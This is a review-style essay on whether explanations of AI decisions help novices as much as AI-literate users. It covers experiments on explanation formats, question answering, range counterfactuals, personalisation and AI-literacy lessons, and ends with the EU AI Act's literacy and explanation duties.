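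Any link between AI literacy and perceived informational fairness could come from how people answer questionnaires. Four questions measured literacy, including "How would you describe your knowledge in the field of artificial intelligence?" and agreement with "I understand what the term *artificial intelligence* means". One of the statements measuring informational fairness was "I understand the process by which the decision was made". Someone who readily claims to understand things will score high on both measures, even if the lender has explained nothing.

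The size of the link is also less certain than the 0.59 suggests. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021), a pilot with 58 people, found a correlation of 0.52 between AI literacy and informational fairness. In the study of 397 people, it was 0.25. The comparison of human and automated deciders found 0.30, but this may not be independent evidence, because some participants may also have been in the study of 397 people. In both papers, the average literacy score was 2.87, and people who received full explanations from an automated system gave an average fairness rating of 3.68.

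Schoeffer and colleagues could use their existing data to test whether AI literacy moderates the effect of explanations, by adding the missing interaction term to their model. About 200 people saw either the least or the most information. Comparing the more and less literate halves of that group would reliably detect only a large difference, such as a gain of 1.4 points for the more literate half and 0.55 for the less literate half. Using all four conditions and the full literacy scale would somewhat improve the chance of detecting a difference.

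## Whether explanations written for novices remove the gap

Most of the common explanation methods, such as SHAP and LIME, began as tools for engineers. Rewriting explanations for novices should help if novices struggle because the explanations were designed for engineers. If they struggle because they lack the concepts the explanations rely on, rewriting should make little difference unless it also teaches those concepts.

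An explanation can help novices without removing the gap between them and AI-literate users. In this invented example, a designer tries three replacements for a chart:

| Gain in quiz points (invented) | Novices (b) | AI-literate users (b + d) | Gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chart | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Version A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Version B | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Version C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two explanations can help novices equally while only one removes the gap, because the gap also depends on how much each explanation helps people who know AI. An explanation can even remove the gap just by being less useful to people who know AI. To distinguish these cases, a study has to test both groups with the old explanation, the new one and no explanation. Most of the studies below compare formats within one group, so they provide more evidence on whether a format helps novices than on whether it removes the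 gap.

### What developers write for nurses and patients

There is good evidence that developers write explanations for people like themselves. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) studied 194 participants in a graduate course on software engineering and machine learning. The participants had to write a general guide to a device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and an explanation of a single diagnosis. The task took about eight hours. The course had already taught explanation methods through lectures, readings and a lab session, and had briefly covered what different audiences need.

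In the first experiment, the researchers varied the policy that the explanations had to follow. Some participants got one sentence and others a detailed list of requirements, with or without a stated purpose. These variations made little difference, and many participants ignored the policy. In the second experiment, the instructions now named the readers, who were nurses and volunteers for the guide and patients for the diagnosis. Stricter enforcement made participants comply more, but most explanations still did not suit their readers. The most common fault in both experiments was framing the explanation for developers.

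The participants were students, whereas developers at a company might have a designer to help them. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, so the experiments do not show how much nurses or patients would have understood. But they suggest that asking developers for a clear explanation is not enough to get one.

### Text, charts and both together

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, textual or hybrid*, tested whether a different format helps by giving experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of an AI system's predictions. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood the textual ones better. Combining the two formats improved correct understanding compared with the visual explanation alone, mostly among lay users.

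This is the most encouraging result for rewriting explanations, because the gap narrowed without a course in machine learning. But the text may have worked by teaching novices a concept they lacked, so the result does not show that they already had the knowledge they needed.

A well-known claim to the contrary comes from the same experiment. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies, cites it for the finding that AI novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to "illusory satisfaction". An earlier overview, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), cites it for nearly the same claim. Ma wrote the survey in 2022 and acknowledges drawing heavily on earlier surveys. Because both papers rely on the same experiment, they count as one piece of evidence for the claim.

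"Illusory satisfaction" fairly describes lay users who prefer the charts they misread. "Benefit less" is harder to justify, because the main results compare one format with another. Lay users could do worse than experts with a chart and still gain as much from it, if they would also have done worse without it. The claim also leaves out the second half of the experiment, in which lay users gained most from the added text.

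A larger experiment supports text over graphics but did not compare novices with experts. In *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025), 293 people saw screens from a weather app and a sleep-tracking app. One group saw no explanation, one saw two sentences of text and one saw graphs designed to contain the same information. For the weather app, the text gave the number of degrees the forecast might be off by, and the graph showed this as a shaded area around the predicted temperature.

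For each app, participants chose which of four descriptions best matched how it worked. The reported averages and differences imply roughly these scores:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 58% |
| Graph | 69% |
| Text | 82% |

The text explanation was significantly better than both a graph and no explanation. The graph's advantage over no explanation could be due to chance (p = .073). People were also more satisfied with the text, which the researchers had not expected.

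Some of the advantage may come from the test, because the answer options were sentences and people who had just read a sentence about the app may have found the right one easier to recognise. The weather graph may also have been unusually hard to read, as Hein and colleagues suggest. 87% of participants were students, so it is uncertain whether two sentences would help a retired person as much.

Participants' sense of how well they understood the apps correlated only weakly (.13) with their tested understanding, and those with no explanation felt they understood the apps about as well as those who had one. Affinity for technology had no significant effect on the results, but it reflects liking technology rather than knowing about AI. The reported analysis also does not show whether the explanatory text helped some people more than others.

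Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) compared levels of expertise in *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* and did not find that text especially helped novices. They showed 66 people a book recommendation with a sentence, a SHAP chart and a network diagram of related books. People scored higher on objective understanding with the text than with the network diagram. The difference was significant among the 23 people who considered themselves AI experts but not among the 11 non-experts. There were too few non-experts to conclude that text helped experts more.

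The measure of objective understanding was also unusual, because people rated how far they agreed with statements, for example that the system had recommended the book because it was similar to their earlier choices. The text explanation gave exactly that reason, so a reader could score well by repeating it. As in the 2021 experiment, people's preferences did not match their scores. They ranked the network first more often than the other formats, and this preference did not vary detectably with expertise.

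Text explanations do not always help. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of a system that made recommendations to a group by combining its members' preferences. Compared with no explanation, neither text nor text with a graph significantly improved people's tested understanding or their sense of how well they understood. The rules for combining preferences may have been too simple to need explaining or too hard to explain in that form. The result could also be a false negative, but it is a reason not to assume that any written explanation will help.

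The evidence supports adding text to a chart more than adding a chart to text. In a thesis by Robbemond, people used a decision support system to judge whether statements were credible. Text and audio explanations were more effective than graphics, and people performed better with combinations of formats than with graphics alone.

*Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations combining text and a chart with 262 lay users of an app for people with chronic pain. Each person first saw a recommendation with either text or a chart, and then a version with both. They strongly preferred the combined version, and adding text to a chart helped more than adding a chart to text. But apart from usefulness, ratings such as trust and transparency stayed about the same. The combined version was always shown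 second, so the order may have affected people's preferences. The questionnaires also measured opinions of the explanations, not comprehension. The study therefore shows what lay users like, but in the 2021 experiment, what they liked was a poor guide to what they understood.

### Answering the questions novices ask

Changing an explanation's format does not help if it leaves out what people need to know. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual procedure by letting people ask questions first. They recruited 24 people through a job agency and an apartment complex whose residents are mostly retirees. Each person voted on whether an institution should adopt one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, or a wristband that monitors elderly people. Before voting, they had half an hour to ask a researcher questions.

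They asked about the data, the system itself, and how and in what context people would use it. When they thought the risks were high, they were particularly interested in why an institution wanted the system and what it hoped to achieve. A feature-importance chart doesn't include that information, and neither did the three panels that Kalff and Simbeck showed HR managers. The panels also left out where the data came from.

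Participants tended to feel more confident in their decisions after hearing the answers. Some still felt their understanding was incomplete but could not say what was missing. This is a problem for any design that relies on people asking questions, because they may not know enough to ask the important ones. A job-seeker who has never heard that a model can learn from biased records is unlikely to ask how the developers checked for bias.

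One solution is to write the questions in advance. In *Better Together?*, Schmude and colleagues gave novices 36 explanations of the employment algorithm, each a question with its answer. The explanations fell into four categories (data, system details, usage and context) and had several levels of detail. Twelve people worked alone and 31 in eight focus groups. All used the explanations to solve four tasks and then decided whether the employment agency should deploy the system.

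People working alone explored the explanations in more depth than groups did and scored better on the tasks, but missed having someone to discuss the explanations with. Groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the system. The results for individuals are more relevant to a recruiter who has to judge a ranking, while the arguments may matter more than the task scores to a works council or citizens' panel deciding whether to allow the software at all.

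The study shows that novices can work with explanations written for them. It cannot show how much the explanations helped, because every participant had them, or whether engineers would have gained more, because no engineers took part.

Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, did include a group with no explanation. They first collected over 300 questions from 17 people who watched driving videos and chatted with what they believed was a self-driving car. A researcher typed the answers. In a second study, 83 people watched driving videos under one of four conditions:

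- no explanation
- a fixed text describing and justifying the car's decisions
- answers to their own questions
- the fixed text and answers to their questions

People who got both a short written explanation and answers to their questions understood the car's decisions better than people who got only answers or no explanation. Answers therefore seem to help most after a short explanation has given people something to ask about.

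However, the evidence is only suggestive. The overall test for differences between the four conditions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (F(3,70) = 2.71, p = .052). The comparisons between pairs of conditions are even less certain, because each condition had only about 21 people.

The driving decisions were also easier to understand than those of a hiring model. The videos came from a study of ordinary driving, so human drivers had made the decisions that participants attributed to AI. Anyone who drives can understand that a car braked because the one in front was stopping, but explaining why a model learned to favour applicants with a certain salary requires concepts that most people don't already have.

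### Ranges instead of single values

Designers can also change the content of an explanation by giving a range instead of a single value. A normal counterfactual gives one value, such as the $14,000 balance in Günther and colleagues' loan example. If the bank gave a range, such as $14,000 to $20,000, the applicant would no longer have to assume that $15,000 is at least as good. She would still have to assume that the advice will hold when she is older and earns more.

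Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, 2026) compared the two kinds of counterfactual in an experiment on house prices. They randomly assigned 236 people to receive no explanation, feature importance, single-value counterfactuals or counterfactuals with ranges. In the first part, participants saw a description of each house, the AI's predicted price and any explanation their group received, then estimated the true price. Only the group given counterfactuals with ranges made significantly smaller errors than the group given no explanation.

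Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. In their regression, ranges reduced the error by about 0.16 units, single values by 0.12 and feature importance by 0.10. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for these effects, so a rough comparison of ranges with single values is:

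(0.164 − 0.123) ÷ 0.07 ≈ 0.6, or p ≈ .6

Ranges may be better, but this experiment does not show that they are.

The ranges also probably did not teach people how the model works. In the second part, participants saw only the description of a house and guessed what the AI would predict. No group did this significantly better than another. The better price estimates in the first part may therefore have come from participants staying closer to the AI's prediction while they could see it.

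In the third part, participants chose whether they or the AI should set the price. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. Participants generally made larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so relying on it more was usually a good choice. Relying more on a worse AI would have made their prices less accurate.

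The researchers recorded participants' experience and knowledge of AI but used them only as control variables. The experiment therefore does not show whether ranges help novices catch up.

### Design advice for novices

The evidence supports five pieces of advice, some much better than others.

Putting text beside charts has the best support, from the 2021 experiment with combined explanations and from Hein and colleagues' comparison of text with graphs. The text should also explain what the chart leaves out, since that is where most of the largely novice participants in Xuan and colleagues' study went wrong. Beside the "Important features" panel on the recruiting dashboard, it might read:

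*Expected salary and work experience counted most for this applicant. This list does not show whether they raised or lowered the applicant's rank, or whether the applicant suits the job.*

A designer who reads this may notice that the panel itself needs fixing, because the software could easily show the direction. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out that an explanation leaves out so much that a full list of its limitations would overwhelm people. It is better to mention only the one or two false conclusions that testing shows people draw.

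In one experiment, adding language-model text to charts made people feel they understood more, but the experiment didn't test whether they did. In another, people without AI experience found text the most convincing format, even when the AI was wrong. A fluent explanation may therefore need to include a plain statement of how often the system makes mistakes.

The second piece of advice is to show few items. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 100-person experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which longer explanations with more concepts and repeated variables slowed people down and left them less satisfied. But in another study it describes, 36 people with varied expertise preferred too many explanations to too few. Short explanations can also fail, since a list of three ranking criteria lowered HR managers' quiz scores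 at every level of AI literacy. Designers should cut items that do not help with the decision, then check that people understand the rest.

Designers should also collect questions from the people who will use the system before deciding what to explain. In interviews by Schmude and colleagues, people wanted to know about purpose and data that standard methods do not cover. The driving experiment suggests giving a short explanation first and answering questions afterwards. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) argues that a conversation can reveal when readers lack knowledge that a fixed explanation assumes they share with the expert.

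Explanations should offer further detail on request. Ma describes a study by Springer and Whittaker in which people benefited from seeing simplified information first and more detail later. The evidence on interactive explanations is mixed. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues with 199 people, an interactive display improved understanding of an algorithm for student admissions, while Liu and colleagues found that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases. Anything essential should be visible from the start, because a warning that appears only after two clicks will mostly reach people who already suspected a problem.

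The last piece of advice, a comprehension check, has only indirect support. Ma describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which lay users often failed to realise how incomplete their understanding was until they saw their test results. Hein and colleagues' low correlation between felt and tested understanding points the same way. A dashboard could occasionally ask one question about the panel on the screen, for example:

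*Does this panel show that a lower expected salary would improve the applicant's rank? Yes / No / It doesn't say*

The third answer is correct for the original "Important features" panel. A recruiter who answers "yes" learns immediately that she has inferred something that isn't in the list. The check would have to be rare and quick, because a busy recruiter will soon click through a daily quiz without thinking. It is unclear whether the check leads to better hiring decisions.

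*Explanation Navigator* (2026) takes a related approach, using conversational guidance meant to correct conclusions that an explanation does not support. Of its 316 participants, 60 reported no or negligible knowledge of AI and only 11 reported extensive knowledge. This sample can show whether the guidance helps ordinary users, but it has too few experts to test well whether the guidance closes the gap between them and novices.

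### Adapting explanations to measured literacy

Software could instead estimate each user's AI literacy and choose an explanation to match. Kalff and Simbeck recommend matching the format to the user's expertise, and language models make this easy. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of an AI assistant for test-taking, gives typical instructions. For novices, the assistant should avoid advanced jargon, give more detail and proceed step by step. For experts, it should be brief and may use technical terms. "Novice" and "expert" here refer to expertise in the subject, but a designer could write similar rules for AI literacy.

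Giving everyone the same explanation can leave experts wanting more detail. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), 10 novices and 10 experts used an explanation tool that required no programming. The novices tended to rate its explanations more highly (p = .082), while the experts were more critical of missing detail. With only 20 people, the difference in ratings could be due to chance, but the experts' complaint is plausible.

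Adapting explanations to novices and experts is useful only if the two groups do best with different explanations. The research on wiring diagrams found such a difference, but studies of AI explanations show little sign of one. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, all three literacy groups scored higher with the panel of important features than with either of the other panels. Delarue and colleagues found that text was better than the network diagram even for experts. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025), a survey of 58 people, knowledge of an app was unrelated to how much detail people wanted. Most preferred short texts with moderate detail.

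Even if novices and AI-literate users each do better with a different version, the software may misclassify people. In an invented example, a plain version raises quiz scores by two points for novices and one for AI-literate users, while a technical version lowers novices' scores by one point and raises AI-literate users' scores by three. Half of all users are novices, and the software misclassifies the same share of each group.

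| Average gain (invented) | Novices | AI-literate users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version for all | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Adapted, nobody misclassified | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Adapted, 20% misclassified | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Adapted, 40% misclassified | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

With 20% misclassified, adapting still raises the overall average by half a point, so a company that looked only at that average would report a success. But novices are worse off than if everyone had received the plain version, and literate users now gain more than novices do.

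The novices who lose out are the ones the software misclassifies as experts. If it relies on self-ratings, these will mostly be overconfident people, who are also unlikely to notice that they have misread a technical chart. Experts misclassified as novices can lose out too, because they may never see the detail they would need to challenge a decision.

Nimmo and colleagues ask whether personalising explanations is a "rabbit hole". They suggest that researchers may be drawn to user characteristics partly because these are easy to collect. Their own findings gave little reason to tailor explanations to these characteristics. A person's age or self-rating is not necessarily a good guide to what they will understand.

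Making an explanation suit its intended reader is also hard. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of task plans for different kinds of readers, and people tried to identify the intended reader of each. They recognised the explanations for non-experts only 36.7% of the time in a construction example and 23.3% in an agricultural one, compared with 44.0% and 90% for the explanations written for AI experts. The model apparently left too much technical content in the versions for non-experts. These results are a reason to test the novice version on novices before relying on it, although an explanation can be useful to novices without being recognisable as written for them.

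Designers could avoid classifying people by showing every version at once, but this brings back the clutter that Kalff and Simbeck warn about. Adding a second format can also lower some people's trust. In the chronic pain study by Szymanski and colleagues, people high in need for cognition tended to trust text or a chart alone more than the two together.

Letting users choose a version avoids both problems, but lay users in the 2021 experiment preferred the format they understood less well. A safer design would give everyone the same short text and chart first, offer more detail on request, and use the comprehension check to decide who needs help. A recruiter who misreads the salary entry would get an explanation of that entry, whether she is a novice or an engineer.

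## Whether teaching people about AI helps them use explanations

Researchers can randomly assign people to take a lesson about AI, though not to have years of experience with it. Random assignment avoids the confounding that is possible in studies of self-rated literacy, such as Kalff and Simbeck's. Researchers can also randomly assign who sees an explanation, which gives a two-by-two design: neither, explanation only, lesson only, and both.

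In the formula for moderation, the lesson replaces literacy, so d is now how much more the explanation adds for people who had the lesson than for people who didn't. A clearly positive d would be strong evidence that learning about AI helps people use explanations, because the researchers would have provided the lesson themselves.

### Picking mushrooms with an AI app

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) used this design in an online experiment with 410 people. On a virtual mushroom hunt, participants had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. An app showed them how an AI system had classified pictures of the mushrooms. One subgroup also saw visual explanations, which combined feature importance for images with example pictures. One subgroup received extra information on how the AI worked.

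People who saw explanations made better decisions than people who didn't, and they trusted the app more appropriately. The lesson didn't affect performance, which surprised the researchers. People's prior knowledge of AI or mushrooms didn't affect it either.

In a second experiment, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2022), 328 visitors to an Austrian media art festival played the game on a tablet while walking through an artificial indoor forest. Explanations again improved their decisions but did not significantly increase their trust. Most festival visitors have presumably never studied machine learning, so these results are evidence against the strongest version of the view that people need prior knowledge to benefit from explanations.

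They say less about d. The abstract of the online experiment gives only the main effects, meaning the average effect of the explanations and the average effect of the lesson. Two quite different patterns can produce the same averages:

| Correct decisions (invented) | No explanation | With explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A, no lesson | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Pattern A, lesson | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
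| Pattern B, no lesson | 62% | 68% | 6 points |
| Pattern B, lesson | 58% | 72% | 14 points |

In both patterns the explanation adds 10 points on average and the lesson adds nothing, but d is zero in pattern A and 8 points in pattern B. Pattern B could occur if the lesson made people doubt the app, and that doubt hurt those who couldn't check its advice and helped those who could.

A simpler possibility is that the lesson helps only people who see an explanation. Its average effect would then be half of d. In that case, with 410 people in four equal groups, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.55 standard deviations. The null result therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

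Another problem is that the lesson, which Leichtmann and colleagues intended to improve AI literacy, explained how a particular system works, which is close to a global explanation of that system. The experiment may therefore have compared two kinds of explanation as much as it tested teaching. A recruiter who reads how one ranking tool works learns about that tool but may still not know what a heat map leaves out.

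### Tutorials and reliance

In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople’s Reliance*, Chiang and Yin (2022) studied whether brief lessons on machine learning change how laypeople rely on models. They concluded that tutorials in a suitable form "can help some people rely on ML models more appropriately". This conclusion concerns reliance on a model's advice, not whether people make better use of an explanation.

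*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes another experiment by Chiang, in which a short session taught a more specific lesson: a model may do worse on some data than on other data. Afterwards, people relied less on the model when the cases were unlike those it had learned from. The same warning could help a recruiter whose software was trained on sales applicants but is now ranking accountants.

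He and colleagues gave 249 people difficult multiple-choice questions about short arguments, along with a tutorial, explanations, both or neither. People answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, which was right about two-thirds of the time, and could then change their own. The explanations highlighted the five phrases that most influenced the AI's answer. In the tutorial, people answered four practice questions. They saw the correct answer after each one and, if they had got it wrong, why.

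Neither the tutorial, the explanations, nor their interaction significantly affected accuracy or reliance on the questions that followed the tutorial. These results matter most for estimating the effect size, d, but the test was weak. With 249 people and He and colleagues' strict significance level of .0125, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 standard deviations or larger.

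The highlights were also not very useful. Only 28% of the people who saw them rated them positively, and the highlights did not improve decisions even without the tutorial. Teaching can hardly help people use an explanation that contains little they need. The tutorial also mostly taught people about the questions and their own mistakes. They saw the AI give wrong advice on two of the four practice questions, but they learned nothing about how the AI worked.

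He and colleagues think the tutorial had opposite effects on two groups, which cancelled out. People who had overestimated their first score rose from 46% to 51% correct, while those who had underestimated it fell from 73% to 55%. Regression to the mean could explain much of this, because people who were lucky in the first round are more likely to have underestimated their score. Both groups moved closer to the overall average of 57%. These figures compare each group only with its own earlier scores, so they do not show that the tutorial harmed anyone.

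Teaching people about an AI system's mistakes can also discourage them from relying on it. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), an experiment with 234 people tested whether debugging an AI system would teach them when to rely on it. The exercise lowered their reliance instead of making it more appropriate. Relying on the AI less helps people who had been following it too often, but otherwise makes them miss good advice.

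### Newer lessons, mostly without explanations

Few experiments so far have combined teaching people about AI with giving them explanations. Two studies from 2026 show that short lessons can change what people do or how they rate themselves, but neither tested whether the lessons made explanations more useful.

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Seventy-six of them had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text, why they make mistakes, and how to write prompts and check the answers. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

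| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Complete prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who had attended also got modestly higher marks on the problems. A recruiter using the "Important features" panel needs similar habits of noticing that something is missing and asking about it.

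The workshop may have taught caution more than judgement, though. The difference between the groups was significant for incomplete prompts and not for complete ones, but the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between the two (p = .23). The follow-up questions are better evidence, because pupils who had attended asked them roughly twice as often.

The cause of the change is less clear. Which classes attended depended on the school's timetable, so a keener class or a better teacher could account for some of the change. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have been less diligent than those who took it. Pupils also practised evaluating and revising prompts in the workshop, and this practice may have mattered more than the facts about language models. Pupils' reports of their own AI use and thinking habits did not reliably predict their behaviour,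 which is one more reason to distrust self-ratings.

The other study, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), used a role-playing exercise about how language models are trained. People who did it scored higher on an AI literacy scale than a control group (55.2 against 51.4). The largest gain was in data literacy, at 1.1 points, while knowledge of AI ethics and the ability to recognise persuasion by AI barely differed. The study examined whether AI literacy protects people from persuasion and did not test explanations. But the uneven gains suggest that this kind of exercise improves particular parts of AI literacy rather than all of them.

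### What a short lesson can stand for

A lesson is a small dose of literacy, and small doses are hard to test. The HR managers in the high-literacy group rated themselves about 2.6 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those in the low group. With important features, their quiz scores rose by about 1.2 points more, after the correction for their low starting score. Suppose that this difference really does come from literacy, that it builds up evenly along the scale, and that a lesson raises literacy by half a point. The lesson should then produce:

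expected d = 1.2 × 0.5 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 0.23 quiz points

If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a two-by-two experiment would need about 3,500 participants for an 80% chance of detecting this. None of the experiments above had more than 410 participants.

Even 3,500 might not be enough, because the benefit may not grow steadily with knowledge. Only the managers in the top third of the scale clearly improved. If people need a lot of knowledge before explanations help them more, an hour of teaching could have no effect while years of experience have a large one. A few paragraphs of teaching can't replace an engineer's experience of seeing many models fail.

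The null results from Leichtmann and colleagues and from He and colleagues make it less likely that a quick introduction to AI will help novices get much more out of explanations. They don't refute the studies that found a link between AI literacy and the benefit of explanations. They don't rule out confounding in those studies either, because a lesson would also have no effect if the real cause were numeracy or confidence.

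Teaching people one relevant fact looks more promising than a general course. In Tešić and Hahn's study, a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations, not causes, largely corrected a mistake that the counterfactual explanations encouraged and that a general course may never mention.

### What the EU's AI Act assumes

The AI Act relies on both teaching and explanations. Under Article 4, in the version adopted in 2024, companies that make or use AI systems must do their best to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy. The companies must consider what the staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect. This duty took effect in February 2025.

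Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, stay alert to the danger of relying on it automatically, and overrule it. Under Article 86, someone significantly affected by a decision based on such a system has the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

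In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to weaken Article 4 so that companies would no longer have to provide this training, and governments and the Commission would encourage it instead. It also proposed to postpone the main duties for systems such as hiring software, including those in Article 14, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Employers should check the current consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording or dates.

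If explanations help only users who already know AI, a maker cannot fulfil the purpose of Article 14 just by adding an explanation panel, because a novice recruiter would still misinterpret the ranking. The Act partly addresses this in Article 26, which requires employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer could therefore choose recruiters who know AI, or try to train the others.

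Training is the less certain option, since no experiment described here shows that a short course makes explanations more useful. A certificate of attendance is therefore poor evidence that a recruiter can oversee the software. It would be better to teach staff what the panels in their own software do and don't show, then give them rankings with planted mistakes and count how many they catch.

The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions affected people, such as rejected applicants, but the duty in Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate or use the system on the company's behalf. Nobody has to teach applicants about AI, so an explanation under Article 86 has to work for someone who knows nothing about it. An applicant who received a SHAP plot would probably get little practical use from her right to an explanation.

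Article 86 does not require a SHAP plot, however, so an employer could write: *Our software ranked you 14th of 60 applicants, mainly because your expected salary was above our limit. A recruiter read only the top ten applications.* The applicant needs no knowledge of AI to understand this or to object that nobody read her application. But the recruiter must read the panel correctly to write it, so the applicant's explanation can be no better than the recruiter's understanding.
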